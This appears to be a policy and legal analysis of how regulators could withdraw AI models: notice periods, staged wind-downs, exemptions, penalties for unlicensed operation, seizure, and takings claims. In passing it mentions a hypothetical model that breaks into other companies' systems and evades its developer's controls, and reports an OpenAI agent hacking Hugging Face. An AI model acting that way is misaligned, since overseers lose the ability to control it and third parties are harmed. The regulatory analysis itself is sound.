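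Users' attachment to a faulty model can make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o is a real example of this concern, since OpenAI had already rolled back one sycophantic update to it, and the quality that made some people want to keep the model may have been part of the danger.

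An agency should consider users' distress when it chooses a notice period. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the effect on people who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retirement. But the agency should not treat the number of protesters as evidence that the model is safe.

### Choosing between a cut-off and a wind-down

An agency has more choices than keeping a model on for everyone or switching it off for everyone, and can combine several of them.

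| Choice | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cut-off | Severe danger that could come from almost any account | Customers' products may fail without warning |
| Staged wind-down | A fault that is unlikely to cause a disaster within weeks | Many customers may wait until the last stage |
| Exemptions for hospitals or infrastructure | Sudden loss could cost lives, and the agency can vet the customers | Attackers may break into an exempt account |
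| Required fallbacks | Critical services, before an emergency happens | The fallback may share the fault or fail when needed |
| Bar on new customers only | Early evidence of a problem, or harm that grows with the number of users | People already misusing the model can continue |

Barring new customers is the least disruptive step because nobody loses a working product. It also stops dependence on the model from growing while the agency investigates. Microsoft normally closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch, six months before retiring it. An agency could impose this bar on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown.

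OpenAI is winding down self-service fine-tuning in stages, starting with the organisations that would lose least. In May 2026 it blocked organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. In July it extended the block to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. Active customers can create new versions until January 6, 2027, and can keep using existing ones until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

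A regulator could use the same approach with the developer that has 1,000 API customers. Suppose the model often invents legal cases, but better warnings and filters make serious harm unlikely in the next three months. On the first day, the regulator could bar new customers and close accounts unused for 60 days. From day 30, the developer would schedule short outages to find customers who had missed the shutdown notices. Most of the remaining customers would lose access on day 90. A court service that needed longer to test a replacement could apply for another 90 days.

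Companies already give some customers more time than others. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised assistants until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost it. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown. A regulator should grant extra time based on how much harm a sudden loss would cause, because the customers most able to pay may also find it easiest to switch.

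Customers need less notice if they have a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and want contracts to require a fallback plan for critical uses. They acknowledge that customers may neglect these plans. An agency could require a hospital to work without the model for one day a year and report what went wrong. The fallback should not rely on the same developer if a suspension could cover all of that developer's models.

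For a few uses, even a good fallback is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start.

### When there should be no notice

An immediate cut-off makes sense when the harm could be catastrophic or permanent, is likely enough to happen during the notice period, and would remain possible under milder restrictions. One example is a reliable way to get instructions for making a dangerous virus from the model, if filters could not block it. Another is a model that is breaking into other companies' systems and evading its developer's controls. Giving 60 days' notice of the danger would also tell attackers how long they had to exploit it.

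Other faults may require stopping only one use immediately. If a model gives wrong drug doses, hospitals should stop using it for dosing that day, but programmers could keep using it for code. If a model encourages self-harm, the developer could immediately block vulnerable users from discussing that subject with it and direct them to human help. Ending a long-standing companion service for everyone on the same day might cause further harm, so the agency should weigh that risk before ordering a complete shutdown.

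A rough calculation can show whether an exemption is worthwhile. Suppose each extra day of general access carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and suddenly cutting off hospitals would cause 10 deaths through delays and mistakes. Giving everyone 60 days' notice would then cause 60 deaths on average, so cutting everyone off immediately would cause fewer deaths.

Cutting off everyone except the hospitals might be better still. If their accounts carried 1% of the total risk, keeping them connected for 60 days would lead to 0.6 deaths on average and avoid the 10 deaths. But if attackers could easily break into hospital accounts, those accounts might carry 20% of the risk and lead to 12 deaths, so the agency should cut off the hospitals too. Real estimates would be much less certain, but officials can use the calculation to see what they need to find out.

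Even without a notice period, the developer can tell critical customers first. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping customer records that make this possible. A hospital that gets a phone call an hour before the cut-off can move staff to the affected work. The developer can tell other customers by email or public announcement. The developer should skip the call if it might alert the person misusing the model.

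### Do exemptions reward becoming indispensable?

Exemptions could give developers and customers bad incentives. A developer might offer its model cheaply to hospitals and power companies because a regulator would then find the model harder to switch off. A hospital might save money by having no fallback if it expected to get extra time in an emergency, and exemptions would then favor the customers that had prepared least.

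Refusing all exemptions would remove that incentive, but patients would suffer for the hospital's poor planning. Narrow, unattractive exemptions would be better. Each should belong to a named customer, cover only the critical task and end on a fixed date. The developer should not be able to sign up new customers under an exemption or use it as a reason to keep its license. Nuclear law already separates continued service from the owner's right to a license, since the government can run a plant that the public needs after the owner has lost its license.

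Customers should also have to prepare before an emergency. A hospital could register its critical uses with the agency and show that it had tested a fallback. If it had not, the agency could still grant a short exemption to protect patients, then fine the hospital and require it to fix the problem. The hospital would then save little by neglecting its fallback.

Even under strict exemption rules, officials would hesitate to withdraw a model that ran in most of a country's hospitals, and the hospitals might all need the same replacement at once. An agency could check each year how much critical work depends on each model, and require some hospitals to use a different one while there is still time to switch.

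## Penalizing operation or distribution without a license

A developer that ignores a revocation order keeps earning money from its model, so a licensing law also needs penalties. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses AI models, so neither yet punishes anyone for running one without a license. The closest existing penalties for AI are the fines in Article 101 of the EU's AI Act and the fines and prison terms for breaking US export controls, listed in govinfo's *Penalties*. American law also punishes people who operate a nuclear reactor without a license or sell a drug that the FDA has not approved.

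Three bills in Congress would add penalties specific to AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would fine developers that deploy an advanced system without joining the federal testing programme. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has separate penalties for failing to register and for disobeying an emergency order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

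| Law or bill | What it punishes | Financial penalty | Longest prison term | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or refusing the Commission's requests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Intent or negligence |
| US export controls, civil (in force) | Any violation | Up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, per violation | None | None stated |
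| US export controls, criminal (in force) | Wilful violations | Up to $1 million | 20 years | Wilfulness |
| Atomic Energy Act, civil (in force) | Operating a reactor without a license | Up to $100,000 per violation per day | None | None stated |
| Atomic Energy Act, criminal (in force) | Wilfully operating a reactor without a license | Up to $10,000 | 10 years, or life for intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Wilfulness |
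| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (in force) | Selling an unapproved drug | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for a repeat offence or fraud | 1 year, or 3 years for a repeat offence or fraud | None for a first offence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Deploying an advanced system outside the testing programme | At least $1 million per day | None | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (proposed) | Developing or running a frontier model without registering | $10,000 per day | None | None stated |
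| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (proposed) | Disobeying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal fine of up to $1 million | 10 years | None stated for the civil penalty; wilfulness for the crime |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Lacking a shutdown capability, or disobeying a shutdown order | Up to $2 million per day, or $20 million for disobeying an order | None | None stated, but culpability affects the amount |

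The reactor and drug fines look small because Congress set them decades ago. Courts can impose larger ones under 18 U.S.C. 3571, a general sentencing law that allows a criminal fine of up to twice what the offender gained. Agencies also raise civil maximums for inflation. For example, Stony Brook University's guidance on export law listed a maximum of $308,901 for 2021/22, up from the statute's $300,000.

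California already has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2025). It concerns transparency and does not require a license.

### Is refusing information cheaper under Article 101?

The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to supply requested information or supplying misleading information, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph writes that a provider that refuses information or blocks an evaluation faces a lower maximum, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Commission's text has no such tier.

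The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. That provision covers misleading information that companies give to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that check whether certain products meet EU rules. It does not cover what model providers tell the Commission.

A lower maximum fine for withholding documents would have rewarded concealment. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion has documents that would reveal a serious violation. If the fine for withholding them were capped at 1% of turnover, the developer could risk a $500 million fine to avoid one of $1.5 billion. Under the actual text, it could be fined $1.5 billion either way. The Commission can still fine a company less for submitting documents late than for defying a recall, because it has to consider how serious the violation was and how long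 it lasted.

It is less clear whether the European Commission can impose daily fines. Article 101 authorises "fines", but it also lists what to consider when setting a "fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment grows until the company complies. The Commission's implementing regulation also mentions periodic payments. Neither text sets a daily rate or expressly grants the power, so a company could challenge a daily fine in court.

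A provider would struggle to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, and for a continuing violation the five years start only when the violation ends. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### What the government has to prove

To impose a fine under Article 101, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that broke a rule despite taking reasonable care should not be fined. American prosecutors must prove wilfulness to convict someone of an export crime, which generally means proving that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The civil export penalty and the Hawley-Blumenthal fine have no explicit state-of-mind requirement.

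The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could make an honest mistake very expensive. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose a developer estimates that it used 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and releases its model without joining the programme. If an audit 200 days later finds that it actually used 1.1 × 10^26, the developer would owe at least $200 million, and a court could not impose less.

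The AI Kill Switch Act is more lenient. It would require Homeland Security to consider the company's culpability, its efforts to comply and whether it reported the violation itself. A minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

There is a good argument for not requiring proof of intent when the only issue is whether a company has a license, because the company controls its training records and an agency may never find out what the company's managers knew. But the fine for an honest mistake should then be small, with much larger fines for a company that continues after the agency has told it to stop.

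### Executives, cloud hosts and users

Article 101 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it to fine a chief executive, a cloud company that only rents out machines, or a customer. American export law applies to any "person", including an individual. It also covers anyone who buys, stores, uses, finances or services an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it.

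Drug law can be especially hard on executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He had not caused the problem, but he had the authority to correct it. The same statute covers unapproved drugs. A similar rule for AI could make a chief executive criminally liable if an engineer left a suspended model running.

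The FRONTIER Act would punish a person who wilfully violates an emergency order or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures a violation". An executive could go to prison for telling staff to keep the model online, but not for a forgotten copy they did not know about.

The bill's treatment of cloud hosts is less clear. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Suppose two cloud partners run the copies used by 400 of the developer's 1,000 API customers. If the partners kept serving those customers at the developer's secret request, they would clearly be acting in concert with it. But if the developer obeyed the order and one partner kept serving them on its own, that partner could argue that it was not acting in concert with anybody. A licensing law should close this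 gap by letting the agency address its order to the partners directly.

Ordinary customers face little risk of penalties under any of the three bills. This seems right because most cannot tell whether a model's license is valid, and they lose access anyway when the developer stops serving them.

### What a fine would cost an imaginary developer

A hypothetical developer has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion and one model that brings in $10 billion a year, or about $27.4 million a day. A single fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about 55 days of the model's revenue.

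The fines in the American bills are mostly daily, so it is easier to compare them with daily revenue.

| Daily fine | Where it comes from | Share of the model's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | FRONTIER Act, failing to register | 0.04% |
| $1 million | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, minimum | 3.7% |
| $2 million | AI Kill Switch Act, no shutdown capability | 7.3% |
| $10 million | FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order | 36.5% |
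| $20 million | AI Kill Switch Act, disobeying a shutdown order | 73% |

None of these fines would take all of the model's revenue. But if half of that revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff, the model's profit is about $13.7 million a day, and the $20 million fine would turn that into a loss. The $10 million fine would not, unless the government could show two violations on the same day. The Hawley-Blumenthal fine has no upper limit, so a court could set it much higher, subject to the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

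The $10,000 fine is the closest thing in the bills to a penalty for operating without a license, and this developer would hardly notice it. The FRONTIER Act also has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating Section 4, which contains the registration rule. Prosecutors could argue that the larger penalty applies to unregistered developers, while a developer would reply that Congress had set a specific fine for this violation. Congress should settle which penalty applies before it passes the bill.

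A fine's deterrent effect also depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be fined. If it sees a 25% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, the expected cost is $375 million, or about 14 days of the model's revenue. To cancel out a full year's revenue, a single fine would have to be $10 billion if it were certain, or $40 billion if the chance were 25%. The larger figure is 80% of the company's turnover, and no regulator is likely to impose a fine that large. The chance of detection should be close to 100% for a model on public sale, because anyone can check whether it still responds, but it is much lower for a model that the company uses only internally.

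Repeated fines help if they come quickly. To match the model's revenue, the Commission would have to fine the company 3% of its annual revenue every 55 days. It must make separate findings for each fine and give the company time to reply, so one fine a year seems more realistic. An annual fine would take 15% of the model's revenue.

Escalating fines work much better. Suppose the fine starts at $1 million a day and doubles every week:

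1. In the sixth week it reaches $32 million a day, more than the model earns.
2. By the end of the eighth week the fines total $1.785 billion, while the model has earned about $1.53 billion. The developer would have done better to stop on the first day.
3. If the developer expects only a 25% chance of ever having to pay, the expected total overtakes its revenue in the eleventh week.

Doubling therefore takes about three weeks to make up for poor odds of collecting the money. Judges already use fines like this. In 2023 a federal judge held Twitter in contempt for missing a deadline to hand over data under a search warrant, and set a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000.

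Another solution is to tie the fine to sales. The civil export penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, so if half of the model's revenue came from unlawful sales abroad, the maximum for a year would be $10 billion, equal to the model's total revenue that year. Fines for small sales could be even larger relative to their value, because the maximum for each violation is at least $300,000. If the Commerce Department counted 1,000 foreign subscribers as 1,000 violations, it could seek $300 million, even if each subscriber paid only $20 a month.

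Article 101 can be harsher on small companies. The maximum fine for any provider with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its turnover, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate.

These sums leave out other losses that companies care about. Customers may not want to rely on a supplier that is defying the government, and a developer that loses one license may find it harder to get the next. A fine smaller than the model's revenue may therefore still deter a company that plans to stay in business. It is least likely to deter a company close to failing, which has little to lose.

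### How injunctions and seizure differ from fines

A developer could pay a fine and keep operating, but an injunction is a court order to stop. A developer that ignores one is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose rising fines or jail the people responsible until they comply. Judges normally grant an injunction only if the harm would be irreparable and money could not make up for it. The FRONTIER Act would remove both requirements. If the government showed that someone had violated an emergency order or was about to, the court would have to order compliance.

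American courts can order the seizure of unapproved drugs, which keeps patients from getting them even if the seller never pays a fine. Under export law, the Commerce Department can seize controlled items "in any form". A person convicted of an export crime can also forfeit the proceeds, the exported technology and any property used to commit the crime.

For AI, that property could include the servers that ran the model. Taking them would hurt a company that had ignored fines, since chips are expensive and hard to replace. But a data centre usually serves many customers, so seizing a rack of machines could shut down a hospital's records system as well as the unlicensed model. An agency should normally ask the data centre to disconnect the developer first, and take machines only if the developer owns them or the data centre refuses. Seizing the weights may not be enough, because other copies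 may exist.

### Uploaders, foreign developers and people who kept a copy

Fines work best against a company with a known address and a lot of money, and people who redistribute published weights often have neither. If 200 people repost a recalled model and investigators identify two of them, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $10,000 per uploader, and most individuals could not pay $1 million anyway.

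The American bills would also not cover most of these people. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, only a developer can "deploy" a system, which includes releasing it as open source. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Emergency orders under that bill would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but would not bind an unaffiliated person who posted one. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts non-commercial use and covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology.

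The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could unintentionally impose severe penalties on some people who upload modified models, because it defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. A student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model and posted the result might therefore owe at least $1 million a day, the same minimum as OpenAI.

A separate offence of knowingly distributing a recalled model would be better. The agency could publish a list of recalled models with digital fingerprints of their files, so that uploaders could check before posting and prosecutors would have evidence of what the uploaders knew. The penalty should depend on how dangerous the model is. Most people who preserve models like Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably do so out of habit or curiosity. Someone who reads the recall warning and still reposts a model that can help design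 a pathogen deserves a much heavier penalty.

Hosting sites should be liable for a recalled model on their servers only if they ignore a notice to remove it. For instance, a site might have to remove a file within 24 hours after the agency identifies it, and block exact copies from then on. If a site were liable for copies it had not noticed, it would have to search its customers' private files or stop hosting open-weight models.

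Fining a foreign developer is easier than collecting the fine. A foreign company that sells subscriptions to Europeans has a good reason to pay, because it wants to keep those customers, but one that gives its weights away and has no assets in Europe can ignore the fine. The government then has to rely on businesses within its reach. Export law is a useful model because it already punishes those who knowingly finance or service an unlawful transaction.

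For people who downloaded a model while that was still lawful, the mildest treatment is the fairest. The US Constitution forbids punishing an act that was lawful when the person did it, so Congress could not punish the download itself, but it could forbid people to keep, run or share the copy after a certain date. Existing export law probably would not cover them, because it requires knowledge of a violation connected with the item, and a lawful download involves no violation. Export rules also generally exclude software that is already public.

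Congress could treat sharing a recalled model, selling services based on it, and merely possessing it differently. Penalizing sharing makes sense because each new copy undoes part of the recall. Businesses that keep selling a service based on the model should also face fines, and they are easy to find. Punishing someone for leaving an old copy on a hard drive would achieve little, and the police could enforce a ban on possession only by searching private computers. Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help kill thousands of people. Even then, holders should get a clear warning and perhaps 60 days to delete their copies without penalty.

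### Should defying an order be a crime?

The main argument for criminal penalties is that a rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, while an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The threat of prison also matters to people who have no money to lose, such as an anonymous uploader or the owner of a company about to go bankrupt. A criminal case lets investigators get search warrants and possibly extradite suspects from countries that also treat the conduct as a crime.

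One objection is that criminal laws could apply to the researchers who make AI safer. To find out how someone might misuse a recalled model, an outside expert usually has to run it, remove its safeguards and share the results with colleagues. A broad ban on using or distributing the model would prohibit all of this. Even if prosecutors never charged a researcher, a university's lawyers might forbid the work. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this by exempting academic use, and the crime in the FRONTIER Act applies only to violations of a specific emergency order.

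Critics can also argue that prison terms would drive work abroad. This seems a serious risk for open-weight models, since an uploader can use a foreign site and a research group can publish from another country. It seems less serious for hosted models, because a developer that moves its offices still needs American and European customers and has to follow the rules of any market it sells to. But individual engineers might move if they thought an honest mistake could send them to prison, which is another reason to require proof of wilfulness.

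Another objection is that the courts might step in too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order for up to 45 days, except on constitutional grounds. Once the order became final, a developer could challenge it in a separate lawsuit, but could not dispute its validity as a defence in an enforcement action. An executive might therefore face prison for defying an order that a court later found to be mistaken. Courts often apply a similar rule to their own injunctions, but a judge considers the evidence before issuing those.

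A narrow criminal offense still seems worthwhile. It should cover people who knowingly defy a specific written order or knowingly distribute a model on the recall list. A judge should confirm any emergency order within days. Researchers could register with the agency for permission to keep testing a recalled model on isolated machines. Late registration, honest mistakes about computing thresholds and forgotten copies should lead to civil fines at most.

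## Compensating the developer: takings claims

A developer that obeys a revocation order loses money and may ask the government to make up the loss. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government can take property as long as it pays, so a developer would normally comply with the order and then sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where winning would bring it money but would not put the model back online.

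As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the government must pay for revoking an AI license or for making a developer delete a model's weights. The closest cases concern raisins, pesticides and guns, and they support different answers.

### How a court decides whether the government must pay

The owner must first show that it had property the Takings Clause protects. A license can count as property when deciding whether its holder is entitled to a hearing, without being property the government has to pay for. If the owner succeeds, the court applies one of three tests.

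The government almost always has to pay when it physically seizes property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers were entitled to any net proceeds from the sale of those raisins. According to Justia's *Just Compensation*, the government owed the raisins' fair market value, with no deduction for the benefits growers got from the programme.

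A rule that leaves property in its owner's hands can also be a taking if it removes all of the property's value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a state banned building on two beachfront lots, which left them worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state had to pay unless the owner's title had never included the right to build. The Court explained in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that the *Lucas* test would not apply even to a 95% loss of value.

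Courts judge most other restrictions under the test from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal lost its challenge to New York City's refusal to allow an office tower above the station. Courts weigh the economic harm to the owner, how much the rule upset the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. The last factor favours the owner if the action resembles a seizure, and the government if it is an ordinary rule for the public good.

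A developer would much rather argue under either of the first two tests. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the common view that owners tend to win under fixed rules and governments tend to win under *Penn Central*. But it finds many situations in which courts apply a fixed rule that denies compensation.

### Revoked import permits

In 1989 Mitchell Arms, an American firearms importer, had permits to import about 9,000 assault rifles from Yugoslavia. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, stopped processing new applications but told Mitchell it could rely on its existing permits, and Mitchell confirmed its order. A week after the freeze, ATF suspended those permits too, and it later banned the rifles.

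In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993), Mitchell argued that it had a property interest because it had signed a contract in reliance on its rifle permits. It did not argue that the government had taken the permits or the rifles themselves. The Federal Circuit held that an expectation based on the permits is not property, so the government owed nothing. Mitchell also lost its claim over a 90-day suspension of permits for another type of rifle.

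The same court later heard a challenge from companies whose permits became void when the President banned arms imports from China in 1994. It found nothing in the law that made a permit irrevocable once granted, according to Small Arms Review. Congress eased the ban's effect by letting in shipments already in port or on their way, according to the Federal Circuit's opinion.

An AI developer that trained a model because it had a license would be in much the same position as Mitchell, even if an official had assured it that the license was safe.

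### Bump stocks that owners had to destroy

A bump stock helps a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018, after a gunman used the devices to kill 58 people in Las Vegas, ATF classified them as machine guns, which federal law already banned. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit refused compensation because the owners' property rights did not include a right to be exempt from a valid interpretation of an existing ban.

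Three years later the Supreme Court rejected that reading, holding in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns, and owners revived their claims. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (2026), Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims let the manufacturer Slide Fire seek payment for the more than 85,000 bump stocks it had destroyed. Slide Fire values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $102 million in total.

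Smith rejected the government's argument that ordering the owners to get rid of their devices was not a physical taking. He also allowed Slide Fire to claim for the cost of destroying the devices and for ten patents, a copyright and a trademark that the rule had allegedly made useless. The rule had been in force for only about five years, but Smith held that a ban can count as a total loss if the agency meant it to be permanent, even if a court later strikes it down.

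These rulings concern whether the case can continue. Smith has not awarded any money, and the Federal Circuit could still disagree with him. Another federal judge has held that a state's bump-stock ban was not a taking, according to *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026), a post on a property-law blog.

### Are model weights property?

A developer has a stronger argument that the weights are its property than that the license is. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights qualify as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it from competitors. Copyright probably does not protect weights, and patents cover only some AI inventions.

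The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret data to register its pesticides, and the EPA used such data when it considered competitors' applications. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so using data submitted in those years this way could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data submitted in other years.

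A developer that publishes a model's weights loses trade secret protection for them and, as a result, most of its takings claim. If the government later ordered the developer to stop distributing the model, the developer would have trouble identifying any property it had lost. Theft of the weights would not necessarily have the same effect, but it could if the thief put them online.

There is little precedent for a takings claim, even over secret weights. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which an owner has won by arguing that a rule took a trade secret outright. The closest case is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge considered disclosure a total loss of the secret. Another thought the total-loss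 test applied only to land but reached the same result under the *Penn Central* test.

The main AI case so far also concerns disclosure. Elon Musk's company xAI claims that a California law requiring developers to describe their training data takes its trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written about AI companies in general instead of identifying its own secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency that July, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page. A developer suing over deleted weights could easily avoid xAI's mistake by naming the exact files.

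### Three orders against one developer

Suppose again that a developer's model brings in $10 billion a year. The government could suspend the developer's license for 18 days, revoke it permanently, or revoke it and order the weights deleted.

| Order | Claim for the license | Claim for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18-day suspension | Very weak, because Mitchell got nothing for 90 days | Weak, because the developer can soon use them again |
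| Permanent revocation | Weak if the law always allowed revocation | Uncertain, and depends on what the developer may still do with them |
| Deletion | No stronger than after revocation | The strongest of the three, unless the law already made the model contraband |

The 18-day suspension would cost the developer about $493 million in revenue, but its takings claim would almost certainly fail. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court declined to treat even a 32-month building ban as a total loss. Under *Penn Central*, the claim is weak because the developer would lose only about 5% of a year's revenue, and a company in a licensed industry should expect short interruptions.

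The outcome of a takings claim over permanent revocation is harder to predict. The developer would still have the weights and might be able to use them inside the company, license them abroad or train a new model on their outputs. Courts give weight to such options. ATF suggested that Mitchell export its rifles, sell them to government agencies or modify them, and the company modified and disposed of about half. TikTok had to find a new owner or leave the American market, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected its takings claim partly because the company still had assets to sell.

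If the revocation also banned internal use, export and sale, the developer could argue that the weights had lost all their value. Smith's ruling on Slide Fire's patents would help the developer because it held that the total-loss test can apply to intangible property, though the Federal Circuit has never decided that question.

Deleting a model's weights most resembles destroying the bump stocks, because the government makes the owner destroy something valuable. The government could reply that weights are information and that the developer still has the drive after erasing them, but that seems unconvincing when the weights are worth billions of dollars and the drive perhaps a few hundred.

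The government has better defences. It does not have to pay when it condemns "contraband or noxious goods", the ground on which Smith first dismissed the bump-stock claims in 2019. A model fine-tuned only to design pathogens might well qualify. A general-purpose model is a harder case, because weights that can help an attacker can also write software and translate letters. The government can also destroy property without paying in an emergency, as Musser points out, but it would struggle to call deletion an emergency measure after months of hearings with the model offline. If it ordered deletion as a penalty for breaking the law, a court would probably treat the order as a forfeiture, which normally requires no compensation.

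Even a developer that won its claim might get less than it expected. Courts award the market value of the property and exclude separate losses to the owner's business. Weights that earn $10 billion a year would sell for far more than weights that nobody may lawfully run. An agency could therefore revoke the license first, order the weights deleted later, and argue that they were worthless by then. A court should treat the two orders as one if the agency planned them together.

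The developer's case would be strongest if officials kept the weights and used them, for example to find flaws in foreign computer systems. That would closely resemble the seizure of the raisins. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) similarly argues that Senator Sanders's proposal for the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it.

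### Can Congress make every license revocable from the start?

Congress could try to prevent these claims by stating in every license that the agency may revoke it without payment. Much of the case law supports this. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a company that knows the conditions and voluntarily submits its data to get a registration can hardly complain of a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

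Hattingh also argues that AI companies cannot reasonably assume today's rules will last, because they are investing in a new industry in which regulation was always likely. But once a company has relied on a settled rule for years, the rule becomes harder to change without compensating the company. Congress would therefore do better to set the terms early.

Courts limit how far the government can go with such conditions. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had accepted the raisin rules by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit that officials can withhold until growers give up their right to compensation. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous and raisins are a healthy snack. A model that can find flaws in banking software seems closer to a pesticide, but if every chatbot needed a license,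 a court might see the requirement as forcing developers to give up that right in order to do ordinary business.

The condition also has to fit the danger. In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking because the path had little to do with the problem the permit was meant to solve. A condition that the developer delete a dangerous model would probably pass this test, but one that it give the government a free copy to use as it liked probably would not.

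A law passed before someone acquires property also doesn't bar every takings claim by the new owner. The Court held in *Palazzolo* (2001) that a landowner could challenge restrictions already in force when he became the owner. Otherwise, a legislature could abolish property rights by waiting for the property to change hands.

The device is weakest against models that already exist. A developer that trained a model before Congress passed the law never agreed to its terms and cannot undo the investment. Congress faced this problem when it banned new machine guns for private owners in 1986. It let people keep the ones they already lawfully had, partly to avoid large compensation payments, according to the Court of Federal Claims. A similar exemption for AI would be dangerous if the existing models were the reason for the law, so Congress might have to accept the risk of paying for a few of them.

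A revocation clause covers only the license, not the model's weights. If Congress wants to be able to order the weights deleted without compensating the developer, the license should state from the start that the government can order deletion and for what reasons.

### Could customers claim?

Customers who built products on the model would have a harder time winning compensation than the developer. When the federal government took over airport security after the September 11, 2001, attacks, a company called Huntleigh lost its contracts to screen passengers for airlines. The Federal Circuit accepted that the contracts were property but refused compensation, because the government had taken over the airlines' responsibility for security and not the contracts. A customer whose API contract became useless when the developer lost its license would face the same objection.

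In another case, a couple had leased land to a wind-farm company, which ended the lease after the Air Force suggested that the project would not get clearance from aviation officials. The couple lost their takings claim because the lease allowed the company to end it, so the government had not taken any right of theirs. Many AI contracts similarly let the developer withdraw a model, which would leave the customer without a takings claim.

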